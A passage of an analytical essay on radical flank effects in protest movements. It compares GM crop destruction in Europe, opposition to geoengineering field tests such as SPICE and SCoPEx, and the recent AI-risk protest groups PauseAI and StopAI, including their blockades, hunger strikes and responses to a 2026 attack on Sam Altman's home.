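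Separating the radicals' contribution from everything else is harder. Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of the European moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, based partly on 70 to 80 hours of reading on GM history and a survey of six historians of the subject. The estimate is one person's judgement, and Harrison had taken part in protests against AI. Harrison also counts every kind of public campaigning as protest, from supermarket leaflets to uprooted maize, so the estimate could be right even if the destruction of crops contributed nothing.

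Harrison attributes much of the movement's success to circumstances that the activists did not create. The mad cow crisis had made the public receptive to the campaign, Green parties held ministries in several countries, and EU rules let a minority of governments block approvals for everyone. Britain and France were both centralised states with strong governments, the kind that Kitschelt expected to provoke confrontation and then ignore it. But they could not impose a policy on GM crops alone, because other EU members and private retailers also had a say. Given these circumstances, a radical flank explains less of the movement's success than the drama of the attacks suggests.

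The destruction of crops does not seem to have hurt the moderates much. Large environmental groups stayed in contact with the people uprooting crops, but supermarkets still listened to these groups and French ministers still negotiated with them. One likely reason is that the radicals mostly limited themselves to damaging plants. British activists also dressed as superheroes and signed a press release as aliens, partly to appear unthreatening. Another likely reason is that by 1999 most Europeans had heard of GM food and disliked it. The academics surveyed by Social Change Lab thought these conditions favourable to disruption, and American protesters have never had them.

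### Gene-edited crops

Since then the argument has moved to gene editing, which changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. *The history of GM crops in Italy* traces the EU's rules on gene editing to nine French organisations that asked for a ban on rapeseed made herbicide-tolerant by mutagenesis. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in their case that gene-edited plants must go through the same approval process as GM plants. The lead claimant, the Confédération paysanne, had spent two decades pulling up plants, and the lawsuit gave it a rule that applied in every member state.

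The EU is now moving to relax the rule. In July 2023 the European Commission proposed to treat many gene-edited plants like conventional ones. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a version of this in December 2025, subject to formal approval in 2026. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through ordinary breeding would be exempt from the GM rules, and only their seeds would need a label. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides would not be exempt. Supporters of reform argue that the public has become less hostile to the technology, and that drought and plant disease have made new varieties more urgent.

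Some opponents have gone back to destroying trials. Italy permitted field trials of gene-edited plants in 2023, after two decades in which it had in practice allowed no GM field tests. Vandals destroyed the University of Milan's disease-resistant risotto rice in 2024 and the University of Verona's gene-edited vines the following winter. *Vandalism and destruction of agricultural research*, a statement by the German environmental group Öko-Progressives Netzwerk, condemned both attacks as an assault on academic freedom, a sign that the movement's allies are less united than in 1999. The negotiations in Brussels continued after the attacks.

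The reform leaves older kinds of GM crop, such as MON810, under the existing rules, and member states can go on banning them.

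## Opposition to geoengineering experiments

Opponents of geoengineering have hardly any radical flank. They appeal to the governments, councils and institutions whose cooperation an outdoor test needs, and several tests have not gone ahead, including the two best known. Geoengineering is therefore a rough control case for how much a movement can achieve without a radical flank.

Most of the dispute concerns two ways of reflecting sunlight. Stratospheric aerosol injection would scatter reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, as a large volcanic eruption does. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for about two years. Marine cloud brightening would spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to make them whiter. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) explains that scientists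 understand the likely effects on global temperature fairly well, but not the regional effects on rainfall, monsoons and farming. Critics also fear that the prospect of a quick remedy will weaken efforts to cut emissions.

In 2010 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to restrict geoengineering, with an exception for small scientific studies. Opponents call this decision a moratorium, but it is not legally binding, and Mongabay's *Geoengineering gains momentum but governance is lacking, critics say* (2024) reports that its wording leaves room for small field experiments. The most controversial tests were all small enough to qualify for the exception.

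### SPICE

In September 2011, British scientists announced a test for the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project. They planned to hold up a one-kilometre hose with a balloon and pump about 150 litres of water through it. The test would show how the balloon and hose moved, so that engineers could model a system twenty times taller that might one day spray particles.

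The British research councils, which funded SPICE, required the test to pass a "stage gate", a panel review against five technical and social criteria. On 26 September, according to Harrison, the test was postponed to allow more consultation. Later that day ETC Group, a small organisation that campaigns on new technologies, published an open letter against the test, which it called the "Trojan hose". More than 50 organisations eventually signed the letter. The team called off the test in May 2012.

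ETC Group and its allies take credit for the cancellation, but the team had other reasons for it. Before anyone proposed SPICE, the consultant Peter Davidson and Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer who later joined the project, had applied for a patent on a balloon system for spreading particles in the stratosphere. Davidson had also been a mentor at the workshop where SPICE began, and the mentors recommended which projects to fund. Cressey, in *Canceled*, reports that Davidson said he stayed out of the discussions of SPICE and told the main funder that he might hold patent rights. Nobody accused either man of acting improperly. But the project's leader, Matthew Watson, wrote that the rest of the team learned the details only a year into the project, and that many of them were uncomfortable.

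Watson's full statement appears in a mailing-list thread, Carana's *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012). Watson also felt that even a harmless demonstration was premature without international rules, though many colleagues disagreed. Sorting out the rules and the patent would take time, and the results would become less useful to the project with delay, so another postponement would amount to a cancellation. Hunt was blunter in Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, saying the funder had taken very long to approve the next step and "we've had enough of waiting."

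The social scientist Jack Stilgoe, who worked with the team, emphasises that the researchers made the decision themselves. His *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (2015) attributes it to their own concerns about the patent and the lack of governance. He is right that they decided, but opponents may have influenced the decision. Harrison reports that the postponement was partly due to expected opposition, and this delay was one of the team's reasons for giving up. Some members also worried that the patent would let opponents claim that someone was profiting. But the open letter came out after the postponement, and there is no sign that it changed anyone's mind on the team. Harrison therefore gives protest less credit for the end of SPICE than for the cancellation of the Harvard test described below.

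*Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo 2013) reports interviews with 29 people from environmental and humanitarian groups, science and elsewhere. They largely agreed that the test posed no direct environmental risk but was still contentious. One said it was "being done for a reason, and the reason is risky." The researchers chose people who were critical but constructive, so the interviews may leave out the most hostile opponents. In separate public discussion groups, almost everyone was willing to let the test go ahead, though very few were comfortable with using the aerosols. Opponents therefore did not need most of the public to object to the test itself.

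### SCoPEx

Harvard's David Keith and Frank Keutsch planned to go further than SPICE with their Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). A balloon would release up to a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, or a similar material, about 20 kilometres up and measure how the particles behaved. Harvard set up an outside advisory committee in 2019 to review the plan. The team then arranged with the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation to fly the equipment from Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, in June 2021. The Keutsch Group stressed on its website that this first flight would release no particles and would not take place without the committee's approval.

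Environmental groups wrote to the Swedish Space Corporation on 8 February 2021 to object. On 24 February the committee received a second letter, the Saami Council's *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (2021). The council represents organisations of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and north-western Russia. The heads of the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation and Friends of the Earth Sweden also signed the letter, as did a programme manager at Greenpeace Sweden.

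The letter objected that the team had not consulted the Saami, the Swedish government or Swedish researchers before agreeing to fly, and that almost everyone on the committee was American. In its reply to the committee's draft plan for public engagement, the team had argued that no single research project should have to settle whether geoengineering is ethical or whether research leads to deployment. The letter responded that those questions had to come first, and that there were "no acceptable reasons" for allowing SCoPEx in Sweden or anywhere else.

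On 31 March the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. The committee had recommended suspending flights in Sweden until the public there had been properly consulted, and the researchers said they supported this. *Sweden rejects pioneering test of solar geoengineering tech* (Goering, 2021) reports that Keith called the decision a setback and said the test might move to the United States. The week before, the US National Academies had recommended spending $100 million to $200 million over five years on research into reflecting sunlight, so the Swedish refusal was not part of a general turn against such research.

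The Swedish groups had put pressure on a company that could easily give in, much as Friends of the Earth had with British supermarkets. The Swedish Space Corporation flies balloons for many clients and had no stake in geoengineering, so it lost little by turning one away. Its owner, the Swedish state, was about to host an international environmental conference and had a reputation for climate leadership, which the letter said the test would damage. The opponents therefore did not need a radical flank to increase the pressure, and Greenpeace, which had sent people to cut down a GM maize trial in Norfolk, only had to sign a letter.

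Opposition explains the end of the whole project less well. In June 2021 the Saami Council began a petition asking Harvard to shut SCoPEx down, and the team never flew in Sweden or the United States. *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's statement by Shaw and Stock, says that the researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work. In March 2024 Keutsch announced the end of the experiment. The statement gives no reason. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous people. That is plausible, since the team used up its best chance to fly on a site where it had consulted nobody. But Keith, the project's best-known advocate, had moved to the University of Chicago in 2023, and nobody has explained publicly why the American flight did not happen. Harvard also continued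 its other research on solar geoengineering.

### Alameda

In April 2024, two weeks after Harvard's announcement, scientists led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier moored at Alameda, California. They wanted to see how the particles spread and whether their sprayers worked. SilverLining, a non-profit that promotes research on sunlight reflection, supported the work.

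The organisers checked that the test was legal but did not consult the city beforehand. Talati reports that they began a public engagement campaign only after the media had announced the experiment and it emerged that local officials had not known its full scope. The city council paused the experiment and then stopped it permanently, although independent studies found no harm to public health or the environment.

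The council was a more effective opponent than any campaign group because it had power over the site. Its main complaint was that city property had been used without proper notice, an objection that people with no view on geoengineering could have made. Alameda is good evidence that secrecy can turn a harmless test into a political problem, but we can learn little from it about the movement's influence.

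### Which experiments met opposition

*Taking it outside* (Low, Baum and Sovacool, 2022) looks for a pattern across 21 experiments from the 1990s to 2021, chosen from 44. They include attempts to remove carbon dioxide from the air and attempts to reflect sunlight. One way to remove carbon dioxide is ocean fertilisation, in which ships add iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon.

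Low and colleagues trace most of the opposition to one alliance, led in the past decade by ETC Group, the Heinrich Böll Foundation in Germany, the Center for International Environmental Law and the website Geoengineering Monitor. These groups have developed arguments that they can use against almost any experiment. They say that it is a step towards planetary deployment, that it could cause local harm, that nobody has consented to it, and that it breaks the UN "moratorium". They then put pressure on the host country's government or the institute behind the experiment. Many scientists share these worries but do not campaign. Low and colleagues find that experiments become most controversial when the campaign groups get involved.

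The table gives the main cases, with Alameda added.

| Experiment | How its organisers presented it | Opposition before it began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planktos, ocean near the Galápagos, 2007 | a source of carbon credits | campaign groups and scientists | cancelled |
| Russian aerosol test, 2008 | geoengineering | none visible | carried out |
| Lohafex, Southern Ocean, 2009 | basic science | campaign groups, through the German government | paused, then carried out |
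| E-PEACE, off California, 2011 | cloud science | none | carried out |
| SPICE, Britain, 2011–12 | geoengineering research | campaign groups | cancelled |
| Haida salmon project, Pacific, 2012 | salmon restoration | none | carried out, condemned afterwards |
| Great Barrier Reef cloud brightening, 2020 | protection of coral | none | first phase carried out |
| SCoPEx, Sweden, 2021 | geoengineering research | Saami and environmental groups | flight cancelled, project ended in 2024 |
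| Alameda, California, 2024 | aerosol research | none, because few people knew | stopped after it began |

E-PEACE and SPICE were university projects of the same year, one American and one British, and both had negligible effects on the climate. The E-PEACE researchers released particles off the California coast to study clouds. They did not mention geoengineering, and campaigners did not oppose them. The SPICE team described its work openly, and more than 50 organisations signed a letter opposing it. Other scientists later complained that the E-PEACE researchers had avoided scrutiny by the way they labelled their project.

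Low and colleagues call this "camouflage", though they say it is hard to tell a disguise from an accurate description. The Australian reef project was in fact meant to protect coral. It also complied with national environmental law and had the consent of the area's Indigenous custodian, so its calm reception may be due more to good preparation than to its label. ETC Group was late to object to it. Ten of the 21 experiments spread crushed rock on fields, beaches or mine waste to absorb carbon dioxide, and their organisers mostly advertised benefits to farming or mining. Very few of these ten experiments attracted visible criticism.

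The sample cannot show how often opposition succeeds, because the researchers deliberately included many experiments that had caused controversy. It does include a serious attempt that failed. In 2009 campaigners persuaded the German government to halt Lohafex, a joint German and Indian expedition, arguing that it broke international rules. Independent reviews supported the experiment, and it resumed within weeks. The experiment showed that the plankton stored most of the carbon only temporarily, which did more to end commercial interest in ocean fertilisation than cancelling the voyage could have. As with Britain's farm-scale trials of GM crops, the opponents gained from an experiment they had tried to stop.

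### Did absolute demands make regulation look moderate?

The movement makes radical demands but does not use radical tactics. ETC Group and the Hands Off Mother Earth alliance oppose all outdoor experiments. Hundreds of academics have signed a 2022 open letter to ask governments for an international "non-use agreement" that would rule out public funding, patents, outdoor experiments and deployment. Other critics would accept research under strict public oversight. If the contrast mechanism worked for demands, calls for a total ban should have helped these critics.

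Some of the evidence fits a positive radical flank effect. Researchers who once expected to rely on ordinary university review now set up advisory panels and consult local people, and Low and colleagues describe this engagement as a growing theme in the field. Protests against Planktos in 2007 led to guidelines under two international agreements. In 2013 the parties to one of these, which covers marine pollution, adopted an amendment that would make its rules on marine geoengineering binding. Officials gave the absolutists much less than they wanted but more than the researchers had offered.

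The timing supports this idea less well for sunlight reflection. Oxford researchers proposed principles for governing geoengineering in 2009, and SPICE's funders had decided on a stage gate before ETC Group published its letter. Experts on emerging technologies were already asking for public engagement because of what had happened with GM crops. Absolutists may have made funders more willing to listen to these experts, but no funder says so in any minute or letter.

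The absolutists also rejected the concession that the moderates won. After Sweden stopped the SCoPEx flight, the team promised to consult people there and look for a host for the discussions. The Saami Council responded with its petition to end the project. Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* argues that the technology poses risks that consultation "cannot resolve". C2G's *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering* calls the UN biodiversity decision too soft and argues for an outright ban. In the bargaining model, a concession to the oversight camp stops almost none of the absolutists' campaign, so a developer has little reason to make it.

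Supporters of oversight do not describe themselves as the winners. In *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* (2024), written after the project ended, Talati, who served on the committee and later co-chaired it, describes being caught between some researchers who think oversight is unnecessary at this stage and some opponents who think good oversight is impossible and conclude that research must stop. Both sides cited SCoPEx as proof. A few weeks earlier, at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi, Switzerland had withdrawn a proposal for an expert group on solar geoengineering because governments could not agree on it. Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024) counts that as a victory over a push to "legitimize" the technology. So in Nairobi the demand for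 a ban helped to defeat the expert group rather than making it look like a sensible compromise.

The opposition to geoengineering experiments may also have no radical flank in the usual sense. The Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, the country's largest environmental group, signed a letter that opposed running SCoPEx anywhere. When mainstream organisations make the radical demand themselves, outsiders have no moderate faction of the movement to prefer. Most of those who ask for oversight are academics and policy specialists, many of whom support research. Simpson and colleagues found in experiments that radical demands alone did not increase support for a moderate group, and the geoengineering dispute gives little reason to doubt that finding.

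### Chemtrails

Believers in "chemtrails" think that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals the government sprays to control the weather. Almost everyone else in the dispute disowns them, but they have influenced American law more than ETC Group has. Tennessee banned the release of substances intended to change the temperature, weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed similar bans in 2025. Offenders in Florida can go to prison for up to five years. Talati describes the pressure for such laws as some lawmakers and members of the public calling for a ban on something that does not exist.

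The bans also cover real experiments, so campaigners got part of what they wanted, even though the legislators were not listening to them. The legislators largely gave the conspiracy theorists what they asked for, rather than turning to the campaigners as a reasonable alternative, so this is not a positive flank effect. They lost little by doing so, since none of the well-known experiments was due to take place in these states.

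Conspiracy theories may even have hurt the moderates. Talati argues that they draw attention away from legitimate questions, such as who decides on an experiment and whose views they seek. A city council that receives many emails about poisoned skies may overlook the few about public consent. Researchers can also find it convenient to treat every objector as a crank. Nobody has measured this effect, and the Alameda council did act on the complaint about consent.

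### A flank among the developers

Developers can also have a radical flank, when some of them ignore rules that their colleagues follow. The careful developers may then look more responsible by comparison, or they may come under suspicion too. The earliest example is the American entrepreneur Russ George, whose company Planktos planned in 2007 to fertilise 10,000 square kilometres of ocean near the Galápagos Islands and had carbon credits to sell. A rival company, Climos, instead published a code of conduct, promised to protect marine life and sought independent checks on its credits.

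Climos did not benefit from the contrast. Campaigners and many scientists distrusted it after Planktos, so it never carried out an experiment, and it closed in 2011. The company blamed governments for failing to support a carbon market, which probably also contributed. George returned in 2012 with a project that dumped iron in the Pacific, paid for by an Indigenous Haida community in Canada that hoped to revive its salmon runs. Scientists who were trying to win acceptance for solar geoengineering experiments denounced this as "rogue science". They had a motive, since condemning George clearly would make their own plans look more respectable. But news reports and campaigners still connected the two kinds of geoengineering. The SPICE team gave up its test the same year.

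In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American solar geoengineering start-up that sells "cooling credits", released balloons carrying sulphur in Mexico without asking the government. Harrison notes that each flight carried less than 10 grams, while an airliner emits about 100 grams a minute. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments, citing the lack of notice and consent and the UN moratorium. Two people launching weather balloons had thus led a government to announce a national ban, which years of open letters had failed to do, although the ban would also apply to scientists with proper permission.

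It is hard to say how much this hurt the cautious researchers. They could no longer run experiments in Mexico, but the leading projects had not planned to work there. SCoPEx suspended its work within the year, but it had already been stalled since 2021. Talati reports that more money is now entering the field quickly, so funders were not frightened off. Make Sunsets seems to have provoked a concession to opponents without doing much visible damage to university scientists' standing. An independent researcher in Britain caused even less of a reaction with two secret balloon releases in 2021 and 2022, using equipment that cost under $1,000.

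Stardust Solutions raises the same problem on a larger scale. The start-up has raised $60 million to develop a particle that it intends to patent, license and sell to governments, and it has begun lobbying in Washington. According to Talati, as of December 2025 it had published no peer-reviewed research, accepted no outside oversight and given the public no information about its outdoor work. It had promised to publish its findings in early 2026.

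Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, does the reverse. In 2025 it announced support for 22 projects on cooling the climate, including five small outdoor experiments, and appointed an independent committee to oversee them. Talati sits on that committee, so the comparison is not neutral. Still, prominent scientists have criticised ARIA for funding such work at all, and people have used information laws to obtain its records, whereas Stardust attracted little public attention until recently.

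Opponents can more easily put pressure on a developer that announces its plans, consults people and answers to elected politicians. If they stop only the open projects, the research that survives will be the kind they know least about, and Talati reports that some scientists are already considering being less transparent. Moderates on the developers' side use this as an argument for allowing public research, much as the ANC's leaders could warn of more militant rivals. The argument has some force, but it also suits people who want the experiments to go ahead. It assumes, too, that opponents couldn't influence companies. Stardust has to sell its particle to governments, which may be easier to persuade than the company is. The Swedish government's space company dropped a Harvard balloon flight within five weeks of a letter opposing it.

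## The AI risk movement and its confrontational wing

Like the opponents of geoengineering, much of the AI risk movement makes absolute demands and pursues them lawfully. But it has a small radical flank, whose members have chained doors shut and blocked entrances at the offices of AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. The movement mainly fears artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans. Its members think people could lose control of such systems and die out as a result.

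### The groups and their demands

Until a few years ago, people worried about AI risk mostly sought influence from within companies and government instead of putting public pressure on them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes safety advocates who do research at the labs, work in government or lobby from think tanks. Groups that campaign in public have appeared since 2023.

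| Group | Main tactics | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers and policy groups | research, expert advice, jobs at labs and in government | mostly safety testing and transparency |
| ControlAI | briefing lawmakers, advertising | make it a crime to create superintelligence |
| PauseAI | lawful protests, petitions, emails to legislators | an international treaty to pause advanced general AI |
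| PauseAI US | lawful protests, meetings with members of Congress | a pause on AGI |
| StopAI | sit-ins and blockades at labs' offices | a permanent international ban on AGI and superintelligence |
| Pull the Plug | marches | binding citizens' assemblies on how to develop AI |

PauseAI combines moderate tactics with a radical demand. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in 2023, and it now has groups in more than 15 countries. Its code of conduct prohibits violence and requires members to obey the law, according to Morgan (2026). But the treaty it wants would stop every lab in the world from training more powerful general systems until people know how to control them. PauseAI US, led by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation with a similar demand and the same ban on illegal action.

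ControlAI's methods are more conventional still. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, it organises no demonstrations, and its most notable success was getting members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction. But in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, ControlAI's US director, Connor Leahy, asks governments to outlaw the creation of superintelligence just as they outlaw private nuclear bombs.

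StopAI, PauseAI and ControlAI all want governments to forbid the most advanced AI, at least for now, and differ mainly in their tactics. If StopAI makes the other two look reasonable, it will be because StopAI blocks doors and they don't. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, this kind of contrast in tactics increased support for the more moderate group.

The policy groups are in a different position because they ask for much less. A minister who thinks a global halt is impossible may find a request for safety tests modest by comparison. PauseAI could therefore serve as a radical flank for the policy groups, and StopAI as one for PauseAI. But radical demands alone did not help moderates in the experiments, and there was little sign that they did in the geoengineering dispute.

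Other groups object to AI for a wider range of reasons, including job losses, surveillance and environmental damage. Pull the Plug began in Britain in late 2025. One of its founders, Frieda Lurken, had also co-founded Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for civil disobedience. In the summer of 2025, two Extinction Rebellion activists sprayed chalk slogans on the windows of Meta's New York offices, and some of the group's members now mentor StopAI.

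A few people work with more than one faction. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, runs Evitable, a non-profit that aims to organise the public against AI risks. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that Krueger spoke at a StopAI press conference and urged people to take non-violent direct action immediately.

### StopAI's first two years

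Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI did not allow. "I kicked them out," Elmore says in an interview with Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The dispute led the two men to found StopAI in 2024.

On 22 February 2025, StopAI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), police told them they could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

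The group was also hostile to people who shared its fears. In the same month, a StopAI protester got on stage at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI safety, and called a speaker with a senior role at Anthropic a murderer. This hostility could help the moderates, as open conflict helped the women's groups in Texas, because nobody at the conference could have thought StopAI spoke for the audience.

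On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He had left StopAI a few weeks earlier amid internal disputes, according to Morgan, though StopAI says it removed him. Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, soon began another strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after fainting. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. Neither company responded, but several national publications covered the strikes.

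These hunger strikes were less confrontational than the blockade because they obstructed nobody and damaged nothing, though some people may still have found them extreme. The research on protest described earlier mostly concerns blockades and damage, so it gives little guidance on how the public judges protesters who harm only themselves.

That autumn StopAI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who thought that frightening people too much made them "shut down", and the group began to talk about jobs and surveillance as well as extinction. Kirchner apparently objected to the new message. In November he allegedly hit Hall during an argument over the group's money and said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me." StopAI expelled him. After he disappeared, the group warned the police and the labs that he might be dangerous, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

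Both wings of the movement then distanced themselves from Kirchner. StopAI denounced his alleged actions and restated its commitment to non-violence, and PauseAI US said it had never worked with StopAI. Radical groups in other movements have often left moderates to condemn violence, but here the radical flank itself raised the alarm. People who knew Kirchner described him as depressed and overwhelmed by fear for his sister. He was still missing in April 2026.

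### The London march and the attack on Sam Altman's home

In late February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. About 300 people attended at its peak, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. Transformer's reporter heard a lot about data centres, water and the theft of artists' work. Da Rui and Fournes, two of PauseAI's leaders, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that people who came because of present harms ended up supporting a pause of their own accord. The organisers had an interest in that conclusion, and Transformer's reporter does not mention it.

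On 10 April 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a firebomb. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. He had been active on the online forums of PauseAI and StopAI, though both groups said he had never been a member.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and listed the group's contacts with the suspect. He had posted 34 messages in two years on its public Discord server. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. After the attack a moderator began deleting his messages, as PauseAI normally does when it bans someone, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them. StopAI said that the suspect had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence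 would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after someone told him firmly that it would.

PauseAI argued that organised, peaceful movements make such attacks less likely, because frightened people who have no lawful way to act may act alone. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, similarly said that the attack made it more important to give people "something other than violence to do." Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and longstanding critic of both groups, argued instead that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause.

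The suspect's case supports neither theory well. He found two peaceful groups, and both told him what conduct they would not accept. If the charges are true, this did not keep him from violence. But he took part so little that the groups may not have influenced him either way. Testing the theories would require counting the people such groups have calmed and the people they have frightened into violence, and both are hard to identify.

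The attack did clearly harm one moderate. Elmore was flying to Washington to prepare a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and landed to questions from reporters about the suspect. She told Goldman that it was frustrating to be "really smeared with a connection to this event". She pointed out that the suspect had used the global PauseAI's server, not her organisation's, but few readers would know that there were two PauseAIs.

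### Jail, a stock market launch and another hunger strike

In June 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, of trespassing, interfering with a business and two other charges over the February 2025 blockade. She began a 14-day jail sentence on 14 August and expected to serve seven days of it (Khan, 2026, *AI Safety Protester Jailed*).

IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes Kaufmyn as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. But Goldman reports that Reichstadter was in the county jail in December 2025, accused of breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI, so Kaufmyn may have been the first protester to serve a sentence but was not the first to be jailed.

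By then, other protesters were using similar tactics for different reasons. On 10 August more than 30 students occupied a building in Washington that housed OpenAI's lobbying office. They were worried about jobs, water use and the political power of big technology companies. Police ended the occupation after two hours and arrested 13 of the students, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

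On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police arrested at least four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) notes that AI researchers were among the protesters. The crowd had thinned by the time of the arrests, but researchers and blockaders still appeared in the same news story.

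Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began posting daily updates on a hunger strike outside the same building. Callender wanted Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Earlier that month, Anthropic had disclosed that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against such self-improvement. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, lists other demands, including that Anthropic spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty and put a notice headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. The strike was in its tenth day on 2 December, according to Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

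TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender named eight conditions and promised to end the strike if any one of them was met. Anthropic therefore knows which concessions would end the strike, which removes one obstacle to bargaining. But it also knows that the strike will end without a concession, because Callender planned to stop if the health risk became too great. Anthropic had disclosed a danger but had not promised to stop, whereas the French government had already promised to ban GM maize when activists went on hunger strike.

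### The dispute over tactics

StopAI defends blockades by arguing that non-violent movements can win quickly once enough people join. Its website calls non-violent resistance "the only answer". Trazzi, who was inspired by Gandhi's fasts, went to a short PauseAI protest and concluded that companies could easily ignore it. Trazzi argues that protesters have to come back every day and be annoying.

This reasonably describes how pressure works, but StopAI has put little pressure on anyone. The activists who destroyed French crop trials delayed new products, whereas StopAI's blockade closed one door at OpenAI until police cut the chain. A blockade that small could attract attention or recruits, or trouble the labs' employees, but it barely disrupts the company.

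StopAI also hoped to use the courts. Kaufmyn's lawyer planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm, so that jurors would have to consider whether AI threatens humanity. In November 2025 someone from the public defender's office walked on stage at an event in San Francisco to hand Altman a subpoena, but the court quashed it the following month. A similar argument had worked for Greenpeace's crop cutters in England, but the San Francisco jury convicted Kaufmyn on every charge the District Attorney lists.

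The prosecution drew more attention than StopAI's arguments had. About 20 members came to a press conference on the steps of City Hall before the trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. After Kaufmyn went to jail, British and American media covered the case and broadcast an interview from inside. If that pattern holds, the group's publicity depends on how severely prosecutors and judges treat it.

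PauseAI argues that a lawful mass movement is needed because politicians who already agree with it have no incentive to act. At its conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that the movement lacks an organised group of voters who will write letters and remember the issue at the next election. They admit that governments agreed on earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without such a group, but think the incentives to build AI are much stronger.

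PauseAI hopes to benefit from a radical flank without being associated with it, as the theory of contrast would recommend. Da Rui and Fournes borrow the activist Bill Moyer's theory that a movement needs four roles, including the rebel who forces an issue onto the agenda. They write that the field needs "radical activists that stretch the Overton window", the range of ideas that people treat as acceptable. But they do not want PauseAI to be taken for a rebel, because they think it would lose credibility. They promise to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence, and say that an association with violence would be "catastrophic" if they did not act fast.

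The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, an essay from September 2025, that a popular movement would do more harm than good. His first argument is that experts keep changing their minds about which rules would make AI safer, because the technology keeps changing, whereas a mass movement needs one simple demand and finds it hard to drop. A movement built around a limit on computing power, for example, might still be defending the limit after it had become useless. Progress is also hard to see, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction the way road safety campaigners can count deaths.

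Leicht also expects other causes to take the movement over. Some evidence supports this. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the post by da Rui and Fournes, estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI. The London marchers also had mixed motives. PauseAI regards these people as possible converts, and its federation can withdraw the name from any local group that strays from its message.

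A further objection is that if funders visibly organise the public, politicians can dismiss even spontaneous support as manufactured. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to strip out a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht attributes the vote partly to their belief that opposition to the ban was genuine and grassroots.

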